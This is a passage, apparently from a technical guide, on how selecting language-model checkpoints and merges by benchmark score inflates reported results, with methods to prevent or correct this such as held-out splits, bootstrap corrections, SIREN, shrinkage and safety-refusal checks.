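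| Every saved checkpoint of all three runs | 68.60 |
| Twelve highest-scoring checkpoints overall | 68.76 |
| Four highest-scoring checkpoints of each run | 68.96 |

An average of every saved checkpoint scored 1.7 points above a typical single checkpoint. Choosing the best four from each run added another 0.36 points, so about five sixths of the total gain came without selecting by score. Because these runs were never annealed, the 1.7-point gain is comparable to NVIDIA's mid-run gain and is probably larger than what averaging would add to a finished model.

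Some of the 0.36 points is probably luck. If all 41 configurations had 1,000 items and checkpoints disagreed on 10% of them, the top four of 24 equally good checkpoints would score about 0.16 points too high on average. Only part of that excess would carry over to a merge, but choosing the best setting adds more, and so do the suite's short programming tests. Selection may still have helped, if only by leaving out early checkpoints, but the published scores aren't enough to determine how much.

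The case for using several runs is stronger, because one experiment held the number of candidates fixed. Huang and colleagues merged the best 12 checkpoints from one run and compared the result with a merge of the best six from each of two runs saved half as often. Selection should therefore have inflated both merges' scores about equally. The two-run merge did better at every training length they compared, but it also used twice as much training, since each of its runs was as long as the single one.

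The advantage of merging several runs nearly disappeared when the total training budget was held fixed. A merge of three shorter runs scored 68.72, against 68.55 for the best merge from one long run. On a smaller model with 2 billion parameters, the corresponding scores were 49.64 and 49.55. The leads were larger, at 0.41 and 0.52 points, when every run had the full budget. Additional runs therefore seem to be a good use of extra compute once a single run has stopped improving, but dividing the same compute among several runs is not clearly better than using it all on one.

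The researchers also fine-tuned all the merges the same way and scored them on 16 tests, most of them absent from the first suite. The full-budget merge from three runs scored 61.52, and the merges from the individual runs scored 60.67, 61.11 and 60.67. The three-run merge's first place is encouraging, but its 0.41-point lead over the best single-run merge is about the same size as the differences among the single-run merges. The single-run merge that had scored highest before fine-tuning tied for last afterwards.

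### Merging models that people trained for different purposes

The quadratic picture depends on the merged models lying around the same low point. Models that different people fine-tuned for different purposes may not, even if they started from the same base. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) measured the gains from merging such models. They used four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each.

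The study's design avoids much of the selection problem. For each number of ingredients, the researchers drew 15 random subsets and averaged the results instead of reporting the best subset. They fixed the merging methods' settings beforehand, used the same subsets for every method, and scored the merges on 16 benchmarks.

Of six merging methods, only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest, gave reliable improvements. It adds the weight changes from each fine-tuned version to the base model. Merging a moderate number of versions this way reliably beat the base model and could also beat every individual version. The average improvement was generally below 1%. More elaborate methods, which try to remove conflicting changes before merging, mostly performed about as well as the base model.

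The largest improvement on any single task was 13.07%, on the PROST test, for a merge of all 12 versions of the smallest model. It came from one of the methods that brought no notable improvement overall. Four models, six methods and 16 tasks give 384 results even at one merge size, so the largest will look far better than a typical one. Reporting only the 13% would mislead readers about what merging does.

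### Why the best checkpoints need not make the best merge

Better checkpoints don't always make a better average, though teams often assume they do and merge their highest-scoring ones. The quadratic model shows why. Suppose three checkpoints differ in only one direction and sit at distances of +1.0, +1.2 and −1.5 from the bottom. If excess loss is half the squared distance, their losses are 0.50, 0.72 and 1.13. The two best checkpoints average to +1.1, with a loss of 0.61, which is worse than the best checkpoint alone. The best and the worst average to −0.25, with a loss of only 0.03.

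The gain from averaging depends on whether the checkpoints' errors point in different directions, which a benchmark score doesn't measure. In the Ling experiments, a merge of the 12 highest-scoring checkpoints overall scored 68.76, while a merge of four from each run scored 68.96, although the first group by construction scored at least as well individually. When the researchers merged 16 checkpoints from two runs in different proportions, an equal split did best, even though one run's own merge was weaker than the other's.

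They also compared ten pairs drawn from five runs. For each run, they found the main direction in which its merged weights had moved, then measured how closely the two directions in each pair aligned. The less aligned the directions, the more the merge improved on the average performance of its two ingredients, with a correlation of −0.80. The pairs share only five runs, so they are far from independent observations, but the pattern is the one the theory predicts.

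The results in Soofi S also suggest that choosing checkpoints by score brought no visible benefit. The equal average of three checkpoints picked by score ranked below the equal average of all 13 from the final decay. The accuracy differences were only 0.01 points in English and 0.10 in German, too small to prove that selection hurt.

### The baseline a searched merge should beat

A team should therefore compare a searched merge with one made from the same window of training by a rule fixed in advance, such as averaging the last ten checkpoints equally. Comparing it with a single checkpoint mixes the benefit of averaging with the benefit of the search. In the Ling experiments, the selected merge scored about 2.0 points above a typical checkpoint but 0.36 above an average made without selection, and only the 0.36-point difference is evidence about the value of choosing by score.

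Equal weights are a sensible default for this baseline. Huang and colleagues show that equal weights minimise the variance when all the checkpoints are statistically alike. In their experiments, three more complicated weighting schemes scored 68.80 to 68.89, against 68.96 for equal weights.

The window needs more care because a bad one makes the baseline too easy to beat. Liu and colleagues' equal average of two very early Baichuan2 checkpoints scored far below the better of the two, so beating it would have meant little. The baseline should contain only late checkpoints that the search could also have used, and the team has to set their number and spacing before scoring anything.

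After a long annealing phase, the comparison should also include the last checkpoint, because averaging may add nothing at that stage. Unlike an incumbent picked by its scores, the last checkpoint has no built-in advantage on the selection set. If the model chosen by a search can't beat either of these two models on unused items, it isn't worth releasing in their place.

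## Splitting the evaluation before choosing

A team can test its chosen merge on unused items only if it set those items aside before it scored any candidates. Once the team has seen each checkpoint's score on the full suite, those scores will influence the choice, whatever the stated rule is.

### The order of work

1. Write down the candidate pool and the rule for choosing. The pool includes single checkpoints as well as merges. The rule states which benchmarks count, how much each one weighs and how to break ties.
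2. Divide the evaluation into three parts. The selection set is for comparing candidates. The confirmation set contains other items from the same benchmarks. The transfer set contains other benchmarks that test the same abilities.
3. Score the candidates on the selection set only, apply the rule, and freeze the winner along with its prompts and scoring software.
4. Score the winner and the baselines on the confirmation and transfer sets once, and publish the results whatever they are.

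A search makes it hard to list the pool in advance. The agent that Peng and colleagues studied tried its 30:70 merge only after the 25:75 merge had done well, so one score determined the next candidate. The team can instead write down the search procedure and the maximum number of trials. Huang and colleagues recommend recording every number of checkpoints tried and the tie-breaking rule.

The prompt format is also a choice. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a small, fully documented model, follows a standard that scores many benchmarks in two formats and reports the better result. In one format the model picks a letter, and in the other the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full answers. Taking the better of two scores inflates the result slightly if the formats are about equally good. Choosing the format on the selection set and keeping it for the final evaluation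 avoids this.

The confirmation set works only once. If the winning candidate scores poorly on it and the team picks another, those items have influenced the choice and now belong to the selection set. Developers commonly track benchmark scores throughout training, so the team should make the split before the run starts and give the tracking software only the selection items.

### What each set can reveal

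| Reason for a high selection score | Lead on the confirmation set | Lead on the transfer set |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky answers to particular items | Disappears | Disappears |
| A good fit to the benchmark's format or narrow task | Remains | Shrinks or disappears |
| Greater ability | Remains | Usually remains |
| Contamination of the selection benchmarks only | Remains if the whole benchmark leaked | Shrinks or disappears |
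| Contamination of both groups of benchmarks | Remains | Remains |

The table refers to the winner's lead over a baseline rather than to raw scores, because item difficulty affects both models alike and largely cancels in the difference.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on chat models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a clear example of a choice that fitted one benchmark. The developers made their decisions using a development suite, then checked them on an "unseen" suite covering the same skills. For IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, they built a similar test, IFEval-OOD, with different instructions. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's results when they removed parts of its training data. The "persona" data consists of synthetic examples, some of which train the model to follow precise instructions.

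| Training data | IFEval | IFEval-OOD | MATH | DeepMind Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 72.8 | 17.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
| Without persona data | 53.6 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 31.8 |
| Without mathematics data | 70.6 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

The persona data added 19 points on IFEval but none on IFEval-OOD. Unused IFEval items would not have revealed this gap, because they contain the same kinds of instruction. The mathematics data, by contrast, added 8 points on the development benchmark and 9 on the unseen one.

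A poor transfer score can also come from something as minor as formatting. The developers found signs of overfitting to MATH, whose answers often have to be in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Their models also used LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics, where it wasn't needed. This disrupted some of the reasoning and made the software that extracts answers fail. Reading a sample of the outputs would show whether a merge has lost ability or only changed its formatting.

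### How developers have kept tests apart

The Allen Institute has continued this practice with its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* describes four benchmarks that the developers held out from their 43-task development suite: MMLU-Pro, DeepMind Mathematics, LBPP and BIG-Bench Hard. Each matches one broad ability that the suite tests. For the 7-billion-parameter model in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the developers ran the held-out benchmarks only after releasing it, so those scores can't have influenced the choice of checkpoint.

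Other teams reuse these divisions. *OPEN-1B* copies the layout of an earlier Olmo report, with AGIEval, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA in the held-out columns. But copying the layout doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is held out, because the team must also ignore its scores when choosing. MMLU-Pro is also an imperfect test of transfer for a team that selects on MMLU, because some of its questions come from MMLU.

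Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Where It Matters*, applied the same separation to checkpoints of agents that work in a computer terminal. They trained two models on each of two collections of tasks. For each of the four combinations, they kept the tasks that the starting model solved in one to three of four attempts. They used 90% of these for training and the remaining 54 to 65 tasks for validation. For every training method, they chose the checkpoint with the highest validation success rate, then reported its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1, which they had not used to choose checkpoints. They made five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in each version and repeated the evaluation three times.

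The new training method beat GRPO, a standard one, by 4.3 to 14.5 points on two versions of Terminal-Bench. Checkpoint selection can't have inflated these leads, because it didn't use Terminal-Bench. The two versions share many tasks, though, so they are not independent tests.

The validation sets were very small. With one attempt at each of 54 tasks and a 50% success rate, the standard error is 6.8 points. In one setting, the GRPO checkpoint with the best validation score solved 11.1% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, while the starting model solved 15.3%. Noise may explain this, or the validation tasks may have measured something different from the benchmark. Agents in that setting could take only 10 steps per task during training but 56 on the benchmark. Reserving the benchmark prevented checkpoint selection from inflating the reported score, but it didn't ensure a good choice of checkpoint.

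### An allocation for twelve benchmarks

He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*, tested merged models on twelve benchmarks of very different sizes. Eight of them measure ability in mathematics, other languages, programming or following instructions, and four measure safety. A team choosing among merges of a chat model could divide them like this:

| Benchmark | Items | Selection | Confirmation | Transfer or safety check |
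|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | |
| GSM8K | 1,320 | | | 1,320 |
| Multilingual MMLU | 60,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | |
| Multilingual HellaSwag | 37,350 | 10,000 | 27,350 | |
| Multilingual ARC | 10,340 | | | 10,340 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 378 | 378 | | |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 164 | | | 164 |
| IFEval | 541 | 541 | | |
| WildGuardTest (safety) | 1,730 | | | 1,730 |
| HarmBench (safety) | 410 | | | 410 |
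| DoAnythingNow (safety) | 15,140 | | | 15,140 |
| XSTest (safety) | 450 | | | 450 |

The three largest selection benchmarks are easy to split. The two multilingual ones have more items than selection needs. Most of their items can go to the confirmation set, since the team must score every candidate on the selection set but only a few models on the confirmation set.

MBPP+ and IFEval are too small to split. Half of MBPP+ would be 189 problems, on which a checkpoint's own error has a standard deviation of 1.6 points if candidates disagree on 10% of items. The team therefore uses all of MBPP+ for selection and checks programming on HumanEval+. If the winner's lead disappears on HumanEval+, the team can't tell whether the lead came from luck or from a good fit to MBPP+. HumanEval+ also has only 164 problems, too few to detect a small real lead. None of the twelve benchmarks can serve as a similar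 check for IFEval, so the team would need to add one, such as IFEval-OOD.

Related items have to go in the same set. The multilingual benchmarks contain translations of the same questions, so if the selection set has the French version of a question and the confirmation set has the German version, the confirmation item is hardly new. The same applies to several questions about one passage, or to versions of a mathematics problem that differ only in their numbers. HumanEval and HumanEval+ contain the same problems with different numbers of tests, so one can't serve as a transfer test for the other.

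The simplest method is to give every group of related items an identifier and, within each subject or language, randomly assign whole groups to one of the two parts. Li and colleagues instead sorted their tasks by identifier and used the last tenth for validation. This split is easy to reproduce, but the two parts will differ if identifiers follow the source or topic of the tasks.

Holding items back makes the choice less accurate. For example, if a team has 20 checkpoints with a true spread of 0.5 points and a single benchmark of 1,000 items at 10% discordance, choosing the highest score on all the items gains 0.54 points of true quality on average. Choosing on half the items gains 0.42. Using the other half as a confirmation set therefore lowers expected quality by about 0.12 points, but it gives the team a score that selection did not inflate.

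The loss can be much smaller in a large suite. If the team selected on all the items of the eight ability benchmarks, weighted equally, the standard deviation of a candidate's own error on the average would be 0.30 points. With the allocation in the table, it is 0.32. The split adds so little noise because it removes HumanEval+, the smallest and noisiest benchmark, from the selection average. The larger drawback is that the choice depends on five benchmarks instead of eight, so being unusually good at, say, GSM8K doesn't improve a candidate's chance of selection.

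### A less noisy selection set

MBPP+ and IFEval account for almost 90% of the variance in that selection average. Extra effort is most useful on benchmarks like these, whether it goes into using a finer measure than right or wrong, sampling more answers, or finding more items.

Heineman and colleagues tested how much a finer measure helps. They divided signal, the spread of scores across models, by noise, the fluctuation between late checkpoints, with each taken relative to the mean score. At 32 billion parameters, the signal on MBPP was 0.167 and the noise 0.047, a ratio of 3.6. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the signal was only 0.064, but the noise was so low that the ratio was 27.

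They then checked whether a higher ratio led to better decisions. They trained models of several sizes on 25 datasets and counted how often the 150-million-parameter models ranked a pair of datasets in the same order as the billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Agreement using the usual score | Agreement using bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 51.0% | 90.0% |
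| MBPP | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| Average of all 30 benchmarks | 77.0% | 83.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the usual GSM8K and MATH scores were useless for this purpose. Small models solve almost none of these problems, but the probability they give to the right answer still varies. A late checkpoint of a large model solves many of them, so switching to bits per byte would probably help less there.

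Averaging scores over neighbouring checkpoints also reduces noise. In the same study, it raised agreement on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. A smoothed score describes a stretch of training, so it is more useful for choosing a window of checkpoints to merge than for choosing a single checkpoint.

### More samples per item

*MaP* combines merging with repeated sampling. It scores merges of the last five checkpoints by Pass@16, giving each merged model 16 attempts at every mathematics or programming problem and counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. *MaP* measures stability with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of checkpoints in a run. τ is 1 if the later checkpoint always scores higher and 0 if it does so half the time.

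| Model | Single checkpoints, one answer | Merges of five, one answer | Single checkpoints, Pass@16 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 4 billion | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 8 billion | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

These are averages over four benchmarks. The paper gives 0.562 for the smallest model with Pass@16, but that model's individual scores average 0.71. For the largest model, the rise from 0.65 to 0.81 means the later checkpoint scored higher in about 90% of pairs instead of 83%.

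Merging smooths the score curve partly because successive merges of five checkpoints share four of them, and this happens whether or not each score is closer to the truth. A comparison of 12 small models is more useful. The researchers trained the models in different ways and then fine-tuned them identically. When the models were scored on one answer per problem, fine-tuning reversed the order of half of the 66 pairs, so the ranking before fine-tuning predicted the ranking afterward no better than chance. With Pass@16, fine-tuning reversed only 15 pairs (22.73%).

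Pass@16 measures something different from ordinary accuracy, though. A model that solves a problem in 30% of attempts has a 99.7% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, and one that solves it in 40% of attempts has an almost 100% chance. Pass@16 barely separates the two models, although a user who asks once would notice the difference.

The researchers also averaged accuracy over the same 16 answers. On GSM8K this gave a τ of 0.50, lower than the 0.55 from a single most-probable answer and the 0.72 from Pass@16. The improvement on that test therefore came from counting a question as solved if any answer was correct, not simply from having more samples. A team releasing a model for ordinary use should select on average accuracy over several samples, and treat Pass@k as a separate indication of how the model may perform after further training.

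Pass@k is unsuitable for multiple-choice tests because random guessing among four options has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four tries. On CMMLU, τ fell from 0.91 with a single answer to 0.30 with Pass@4.

### Larger benchmarks, and benchmarks to leave out

Adding items reduces the effect of luck on individual questions, and the Olmo 3 developers replaced samples of 1,000 items with full benchmarks where they could. But Heineman and colleagues found diminishing returns on some benchmarks after about 1,000 items. Scores on a sample of 300 questions from ARC-Easy, a school science test, fluctuated less between checkpoints than scores on AutoBencher, a collection of more than 30,000 machine-written questions.

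The formula for a checkpoint's own error assumes that answers change independently. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the Olmo 3 developers found that models usually swung between favouring the more common answer and the less common one. A swing like this changes many answers at once, so a larger test doesn't average it out. They dropped BoolQ for this reason.

A team can find such benchmarks by scoring the last checkpoints of an earlier run. Heineman and colleagues found that 20 checkpoints were enough to estimate the noise to within 20% in most cases. The earlier model should be similar in size to the new one, because the signal-to-noise ratio changes with scale. On SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, the ratio fell from 8.7 at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.0 at 32 billion. On a 500-problem version of MATH, it rose from 0.9 to 4.3 over the same range.

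*InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a 209-billion-parameter model, describes a more elaborate way of choosing a suite. Its developers started with 44 candidate tests and counted how many of 24 published model reports used each one. They then measured four other properties:

- how often answers to individual questions changed between late checkpoints
- how well two random halves of the test agreed about the models
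- what share of model pairs the test could tell apart
- how closely its ranking of models matched those of other tests in the same area

They generally kept the most popular tests but removed near-duplicates and tests that were both unpopular and low-quality. This left 23 tests.

| | Chosen suite | Random suites, mean (5th to 95th percentile) | Most popular tests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model pairs told apart | 74.6% | 71.8% (67.7 to 75.8) | 71.9% |
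| Agreement between halves | 0.883 | 0.866 (0.842 to 0.891) | 0.867 |
| Spread of model averages (points) | 1.82 | 1.69 (1.42 to 1.95) | 1.56 |
| Agreement with the ranking from all 44 tests | 0.769 | 0.782 (0.615 to 0.923) | 0.667 |

The chosen suite did better than the popular one on every row, but the improvement is modest because each of its values lies within the range for random suites. The developers also kept GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and ARC-Challenge, which failed their quality standard, because other teams report them. They warn readers not to read much into small differences on these four tests. A team choosing checkpoints could go further and report such tests without using them to choose.

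If a team drops a benchmark as too noisy after seeing that its preferred merge scores badly on it, the removal favours that merge. The Olmo 3 developers avoided this problem by measuring noise on checkpoints from earlier runs.

### When a lower loss is the wrong guide

Validation loss on ordinary text is less noisy than most benchmark scores, but it averages over every kind of text. A merge can lower it by predicting common phrases slightly better while getting no better at mathematics. Bits per byte on benchmark answers is closer to the ability being tested, but it measures the probability the model gives to the reference answer, not what the model would write by itself. A checkpoint that solves a problem differently from the reference solution may score worse because it gives that solution a low probability. Another may give the correct answer a high probability when shown it but make a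 mistake early in its own reasoning.

Heineman and colleagues found that bits per byte made a 13-billion-parameter model's results easier to forecast from smaller models on 73% of benchmarks. But the forecast error rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading test, and from 3.5% to 18.6% on a set of Jeopardy quiz questions. Both tests require short written answers, so a team can't assume that bits per byte is better for every test of this kind.

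Huang and colleagues chose by accuracy. They acknowledge that choosing by loss might have given different results, and that only a rerun could settle it. A team can check this by ranking the checkpoints from an earlier run both ways, with accuracy averaged over many samples. If the rankings agree for mathematics but not for instruction following, the selection rule can use bits per byte for mathematics and repeated sampling for instruction following.

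### Safety and other behaviour outside the suite

A suite that measures only ability can miss large changes in a model's behavior. The *Tulu 3* experiments included an 8-billion-parameter model trained without safety data. Its average fell by only 0.4 points on five development benchmarks and 0.2 on five unseen ones. None of the ten tested whether the model refused harmful requests, so a team using them alone would have seen almost no difference.

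Merging can weaken refusals by diluting the training that produced them. He et al. fine-tuned separate versions of each base model for five purposes, including safety, and then merged them. In an equal average of five such models, the safety model contributes only a fifth of the weight change from its fine-tuning. Refusals won't necessarily fall by the same proportion, but there is no reason to expect them to be unaffected. The risk should be smaller for checkpoints saved after the same safety training, because they share most of that change. It is larger when a merge includes checkpoints from before that training.

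Safety needs its own score because an average can hide a large drop in it. He and colleagues divide a merge's performance in each of the five areas by that of the specialised model, then average the results. A merge that matches the specialists in four areas but keeps only 70% of the safety score would still get 0.94. Three of their safety tests measure how often a model refuses. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on these, so the fourth, XSTest, also includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

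Before choosing, the team should limit how far the merge's refusal rate on harmful requests may fall below the baseline's, for example to two points, and set a similar limit for wrongly refusing harmless requests. On HarmBench's 410 requests, a fall from 95% to 92% would mean about 12 more harmful answers, few enough to read individually. If the winner fails and the team moves on to the runner-up, the safety tests have become part of the selection. WildGuardTest and DoAnythingNow are large enough to split, so some prompts can be held back for a final check.

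Refusal tests provide little information about a base model that hasn't yet learned to hold a conversation. The team can first fine-tune a merge of pre-training checkpoints and the baseline with the same data and settings, as Huang and colleagues did for their ability tests, and then compare how often each refuses.

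## Correcting the winner's score when few unused items remain

A team that has scored its candidates on every available item has none left for a confirmation set. But if it saved each candidate's result on each item, not only the totals, it can still estimate how much of the winning score came from selection. Some of the methods below need only those saved results. Others need a few hundred unused items, or restrictions the team set before the search began.

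### Repeating the contest on fewer items

Xu and colleagues correct leaderboard scores with the m-out-of-N bootstrap, which starts from a table of every candidate's result on each of N items.

1. Draw m items at random, with m smaller than N. Put each item back before the next draw, so that some items appear more than once.
2. Score all the candidates on the drawn items and find the winner.
3. Take that winner's score on the drawn items and subtract its score on all N items. The difference is its excess.
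4. Repeat this a few thousand times, average the excesses and multiply by √(m/N).
5. Subtract the result from the top score on the full benchmark.

Suppose candidates A and B score 71.0 and 70.8 on 1,000 items, and each resample has 501 items. In the first resample B wins with 72.6, an excess of 1.8 points over its score on all 1,000 items. In the second A wins with 71.4, an excess of 0.4. The third happens to contain hard items, and A wins with 70.3, an excess of −0.7. Multiplying the average excess, 0.5, by √(501/1,000), or 0.71, gives a correction of 0.35 points. Three resamples are far too few in practice, but the arithmetic is the same with 5,000.

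The factor is needed because luck affects scores more on 501 items than on 1,000. The resamples are smaller than the benchmark because an ordinary bootstrap, which draws N items each time, underestimates the excess. A's observed lead is partly luck, but the bootstrap treats all of it as real, so A wins too many of the resamples. With fewer items per resample, chance differences are larger than small observed leads, so nearly equal candidates change places about as often as they would on new benchmarks.

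By default, Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 items. They applied this default to SWE-bench Verified, where two of the 173 systems were tied for the lead at 79.2%. The correction was 0.90 points, which lowered both scores to 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.90 points.

The 0.90-point correction is an average over first and second place, because the leaders were tied. For a team with a single winner, the relevant correction is the one for first place alone, which is 1.12 points. That correction also depends on the size of the resamples, and rises to 1.91 points when each has only 12 tasks.

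### How well the correction works

Xu and colleagues checked the method on 14 benchmarks by randomly splitting each in half 200 times. They picked the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. On average, the winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points. Subtracting the correction, calculated from the first half alone, reduced this error to 0.73 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points. On the smallest benchmark, a 50-item test of following instructions, it fell from 7.83 to 3.22 points, so a large part of the inflation remained.

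They also simulated 100 benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, in which they knew every system's true accuracy, and compared four corrections. The last column shows the root mean squared error, which includes both bias and random error.

| Correction | Average error left in the winner's score (points) | Root mean squared error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | +0.21 | 1.55 |
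| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Repeated half-splits | +0.06 | 1.64 |
| Shrinkage | +1.10 | 1.75 |

The half-split correction uses this check to adjust the winner's score. It averages the winner's drop in score from one half of the items to the other over 200 splits, then multiplies the average by √½ because scores on half the items are noisier than scores on all of them. The correction removed nearly all the bias, but its estimates varied more from one benchmark to the next.

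Even the best correction left a typical error of about 1.5 points. Most of that error is shared by all candidates, and reanalyzing the same items cannot remove it. A corrected score can therefore be far off in a particular case, even though it is about right on average.

The method can also subtract too much. When one of two models was truly 10 points better on 500 tasks, selection inflated the winner's score by only 0.01 points, but the average correction was 0.18. The method subtracts too little when it treats related items as independent. On a test of telecom customer service, the correction was 0.18 points when Xu and colleagues resampled tasks independently and 1.05 when they let tasks about the same kind of issue vary together. The second figure is rough because there were only three kinds of issue, but the difference shows how much the assumption of independence can matter.

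For late checkpoints and their merges, the default m is probably a little too large. In simulations with 20 equally good models, 500 items and 75% accuracy, the typical error over the whole ranking was 0.83 points with m = N^0.9 and 0.67 with m = N^0.5. When the models differed slightly, the two settings gave nearly the same error. But very small resamples contain few items on which two merges differ. If the merges disagree on 4% of 1,000 items, a resample of 63 items includes two or three of those, while one of 251 (N^0.8) includes about ten. An m near N^0.8 seems a sensible compromise.

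For a suite average, the team should resample each benchmark separately and draw the same fraction of items from each, such as half, so that a single rescaling factor is correct for the whole suite. It should keep related items together, as when splitting a benchmark.

### SIREN: using a small pool for both choosing and testing

Suppose the team finishes its search with 500 unused items. It could choose among its best few merges on 250 of them and test the winner on the other 250, but both steps would be noisy and the result would depend on the split. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose SIREN, a method that repeats the split many times. They designed it for searches over prompts, the instructions a model receives with each question.

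1. End the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Score the shortlist on items that the search never used, and randomly divide those items into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Turn the scores on the first half into weights that add up to one, with higher scores getting more weight.
4. Average the candidates' scores on the held-out half using those weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random divisions, reusing the saved answers, and average the results. The main experiments use ten.

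In simulations with 500 items, five splits gave a confidence interval 22% narrower than one split, and ten splits narrowed it by only another 4%. The interval was still about 5 points wide, so repeated splitting doesn't fully make up for having few items. The theory also assumes that the shortlist is fixed and that the weights change smoothly with the scores. When Zhang and colleagues gave all the weight to the top scorer instead, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when two candidates were close.

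SIREN estimates the performance of a rule that picks a candidate at random from the shortlist, with probabilities equal to the weights, rather than the performance of one model. In the main experiments, the weight is proportional to exp(score), with accuracy written as a fraction, so the weights are almost equal. If the best of ten prompts scores 0.23 and the other nine score 0.16, the best gets a weight of 10.6%, compared with an equal share of 10%. The estimate is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist.

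Zhang and colleagues tested 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, with two search methods and four search budgets, for 176 combinations. The shortlists had six or ten prompts, and the evaluation pools had 1,251 and 1,101 items. They compared each reported score with a reference value for the random-pick rule. The top prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. SIREN's estimate also matched the reference on whether the search had beaten the default prompt in 167 of the 176 combinations, compared with 109 for the top prompt's score.

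Most of that gap exists because the best prompt really is better than a random one from the list, not because its score is inflated. For Phi-3.5 on mathematics, with random search and the smallest budget, the random-pick rule had 17.5% accuracy, below the default prompt's 19.2%. The top prompt scored 23.4%. When the researchers picked the best prompt on half the items and scored it on the other half, the average over ten splits was 23.5%. A team that planned to use the top prompt would have been wrong to conclude from SIREN's 17.4% that the search had failed.

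In a second analysis, Zhang and colleagues compared each method's estimate with the value it was meant to estimate. In this comparison, the top score was too high by only 0.22 points on average. Both methods had similar average errors (0.22 and 0.24 points) and were right about the default prompt in 165 cases. Choosing among six to ten prompts that differ in quality, on more than a thousand items that the search hadn't used, evidently inflates the top score only slightly.

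Selecting the highest score inflates it much more when the candidates are equally good. In a simulation with 500 items, the best score was too high by 1.5 points with three identical candidates and by 4.0 points with 50, close to what the inflation formula predicts. A system selected from 50 candidates looked better than an equally good one selected from three in 94% of trials.

The random-pick rule is less of a problem for merges than it was for prompts, because the shortlisted merges are usually close in quality. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of ten is on average 0.3 points above the mean, so SIREN would understate the best merge's accuracy by about that much. The larger problem is that SIREN needs items that weren't used to choose the checkpoints or build the merges. If it were run on the original selection set, the scores on both halves would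 still be inflated by all the luck in those earlier choices.

### Pulling the top score towards the average

Shrinkage moves every score part of the way towards the average of the pool:

corrected score = pool average + h² × (score − pool average)

Here h² is again the share of the variance that comes from true quality. In the earlier example of 20 checkpoints with a true spread of 0.5 points, h² was one third, so shrinkage would cut the winner's lead from 1.62 points to 0.54. The ranking stays the same, since every candidate moves by the same proportion.

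The correction depends on h², which is hard to estimate well from a small pool. The variance of 20 scores has a standard error of about a third of its value, so the measured variance of 0.75 in the example could easily have been 0.51 or 0.99. After subtracting the 0.50 due to luck, h² would be almost zero at 0.51 and one half at 0.99. The same winner's lead could therefore shrink to almost nothing or to 0.8 points.

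Assuming the wrong kind of noise weakens the correction more. The version that Xu and colleagues tested treats each system's number of correct answers as if it came from its own independent series of coin flips. It removed only 22% of the winner's bias, probably because the 173 systems differed so widely that the correction treated nearly all the variation in their scores as real.

With late checkpoints, the same formula would err in the other direction. At 70% accuracy on 1,000 items, independent sampling error alone would give the scores a variance of 2.1 squared percentage points. The checkpoints' actual scores have a variance of only 0.75, because they share most of their sampling error. The formula would therefore attribute all the variation to noise and shrink the winner's lead to zero, although a third of it is real. A team has to estimate the noise from discordant items, not from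 the standard error of a single score.

Merge scores should shrink towards the average merge score, and single-checkpoint scores towards the average checkpoint score. If merges are generally better than single checkpoints, pulling both towards a common average hides part of the benefit of merging.

### Limiting what the team learns from each score

Two methods from 2015 are designed to prevent the problem rather than correct it. In both, a program sits between the team and the held-out items and limits what it releases. A lot of later work on reusing test data builds on their theory.

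Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described the first, Thresholdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The team has full access to one set of items, here the selection set, while the program keeps a second set hidden. The program compares each candidate's scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the selection score, so the team learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The program also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single hidden item affects the answers much and the team has little opportunity to fit its choices to particular items.

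This can expose gross overfitting, but the inflation in merging is usually too small to detect this way. With 1,000 items in each set and 70% accuracy, a single model's scores on the two sets differ by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. A threshold of 4 points would avoid wasting the budget on such differences, but it would miss a winner whose selection score was 1.3 points too high.

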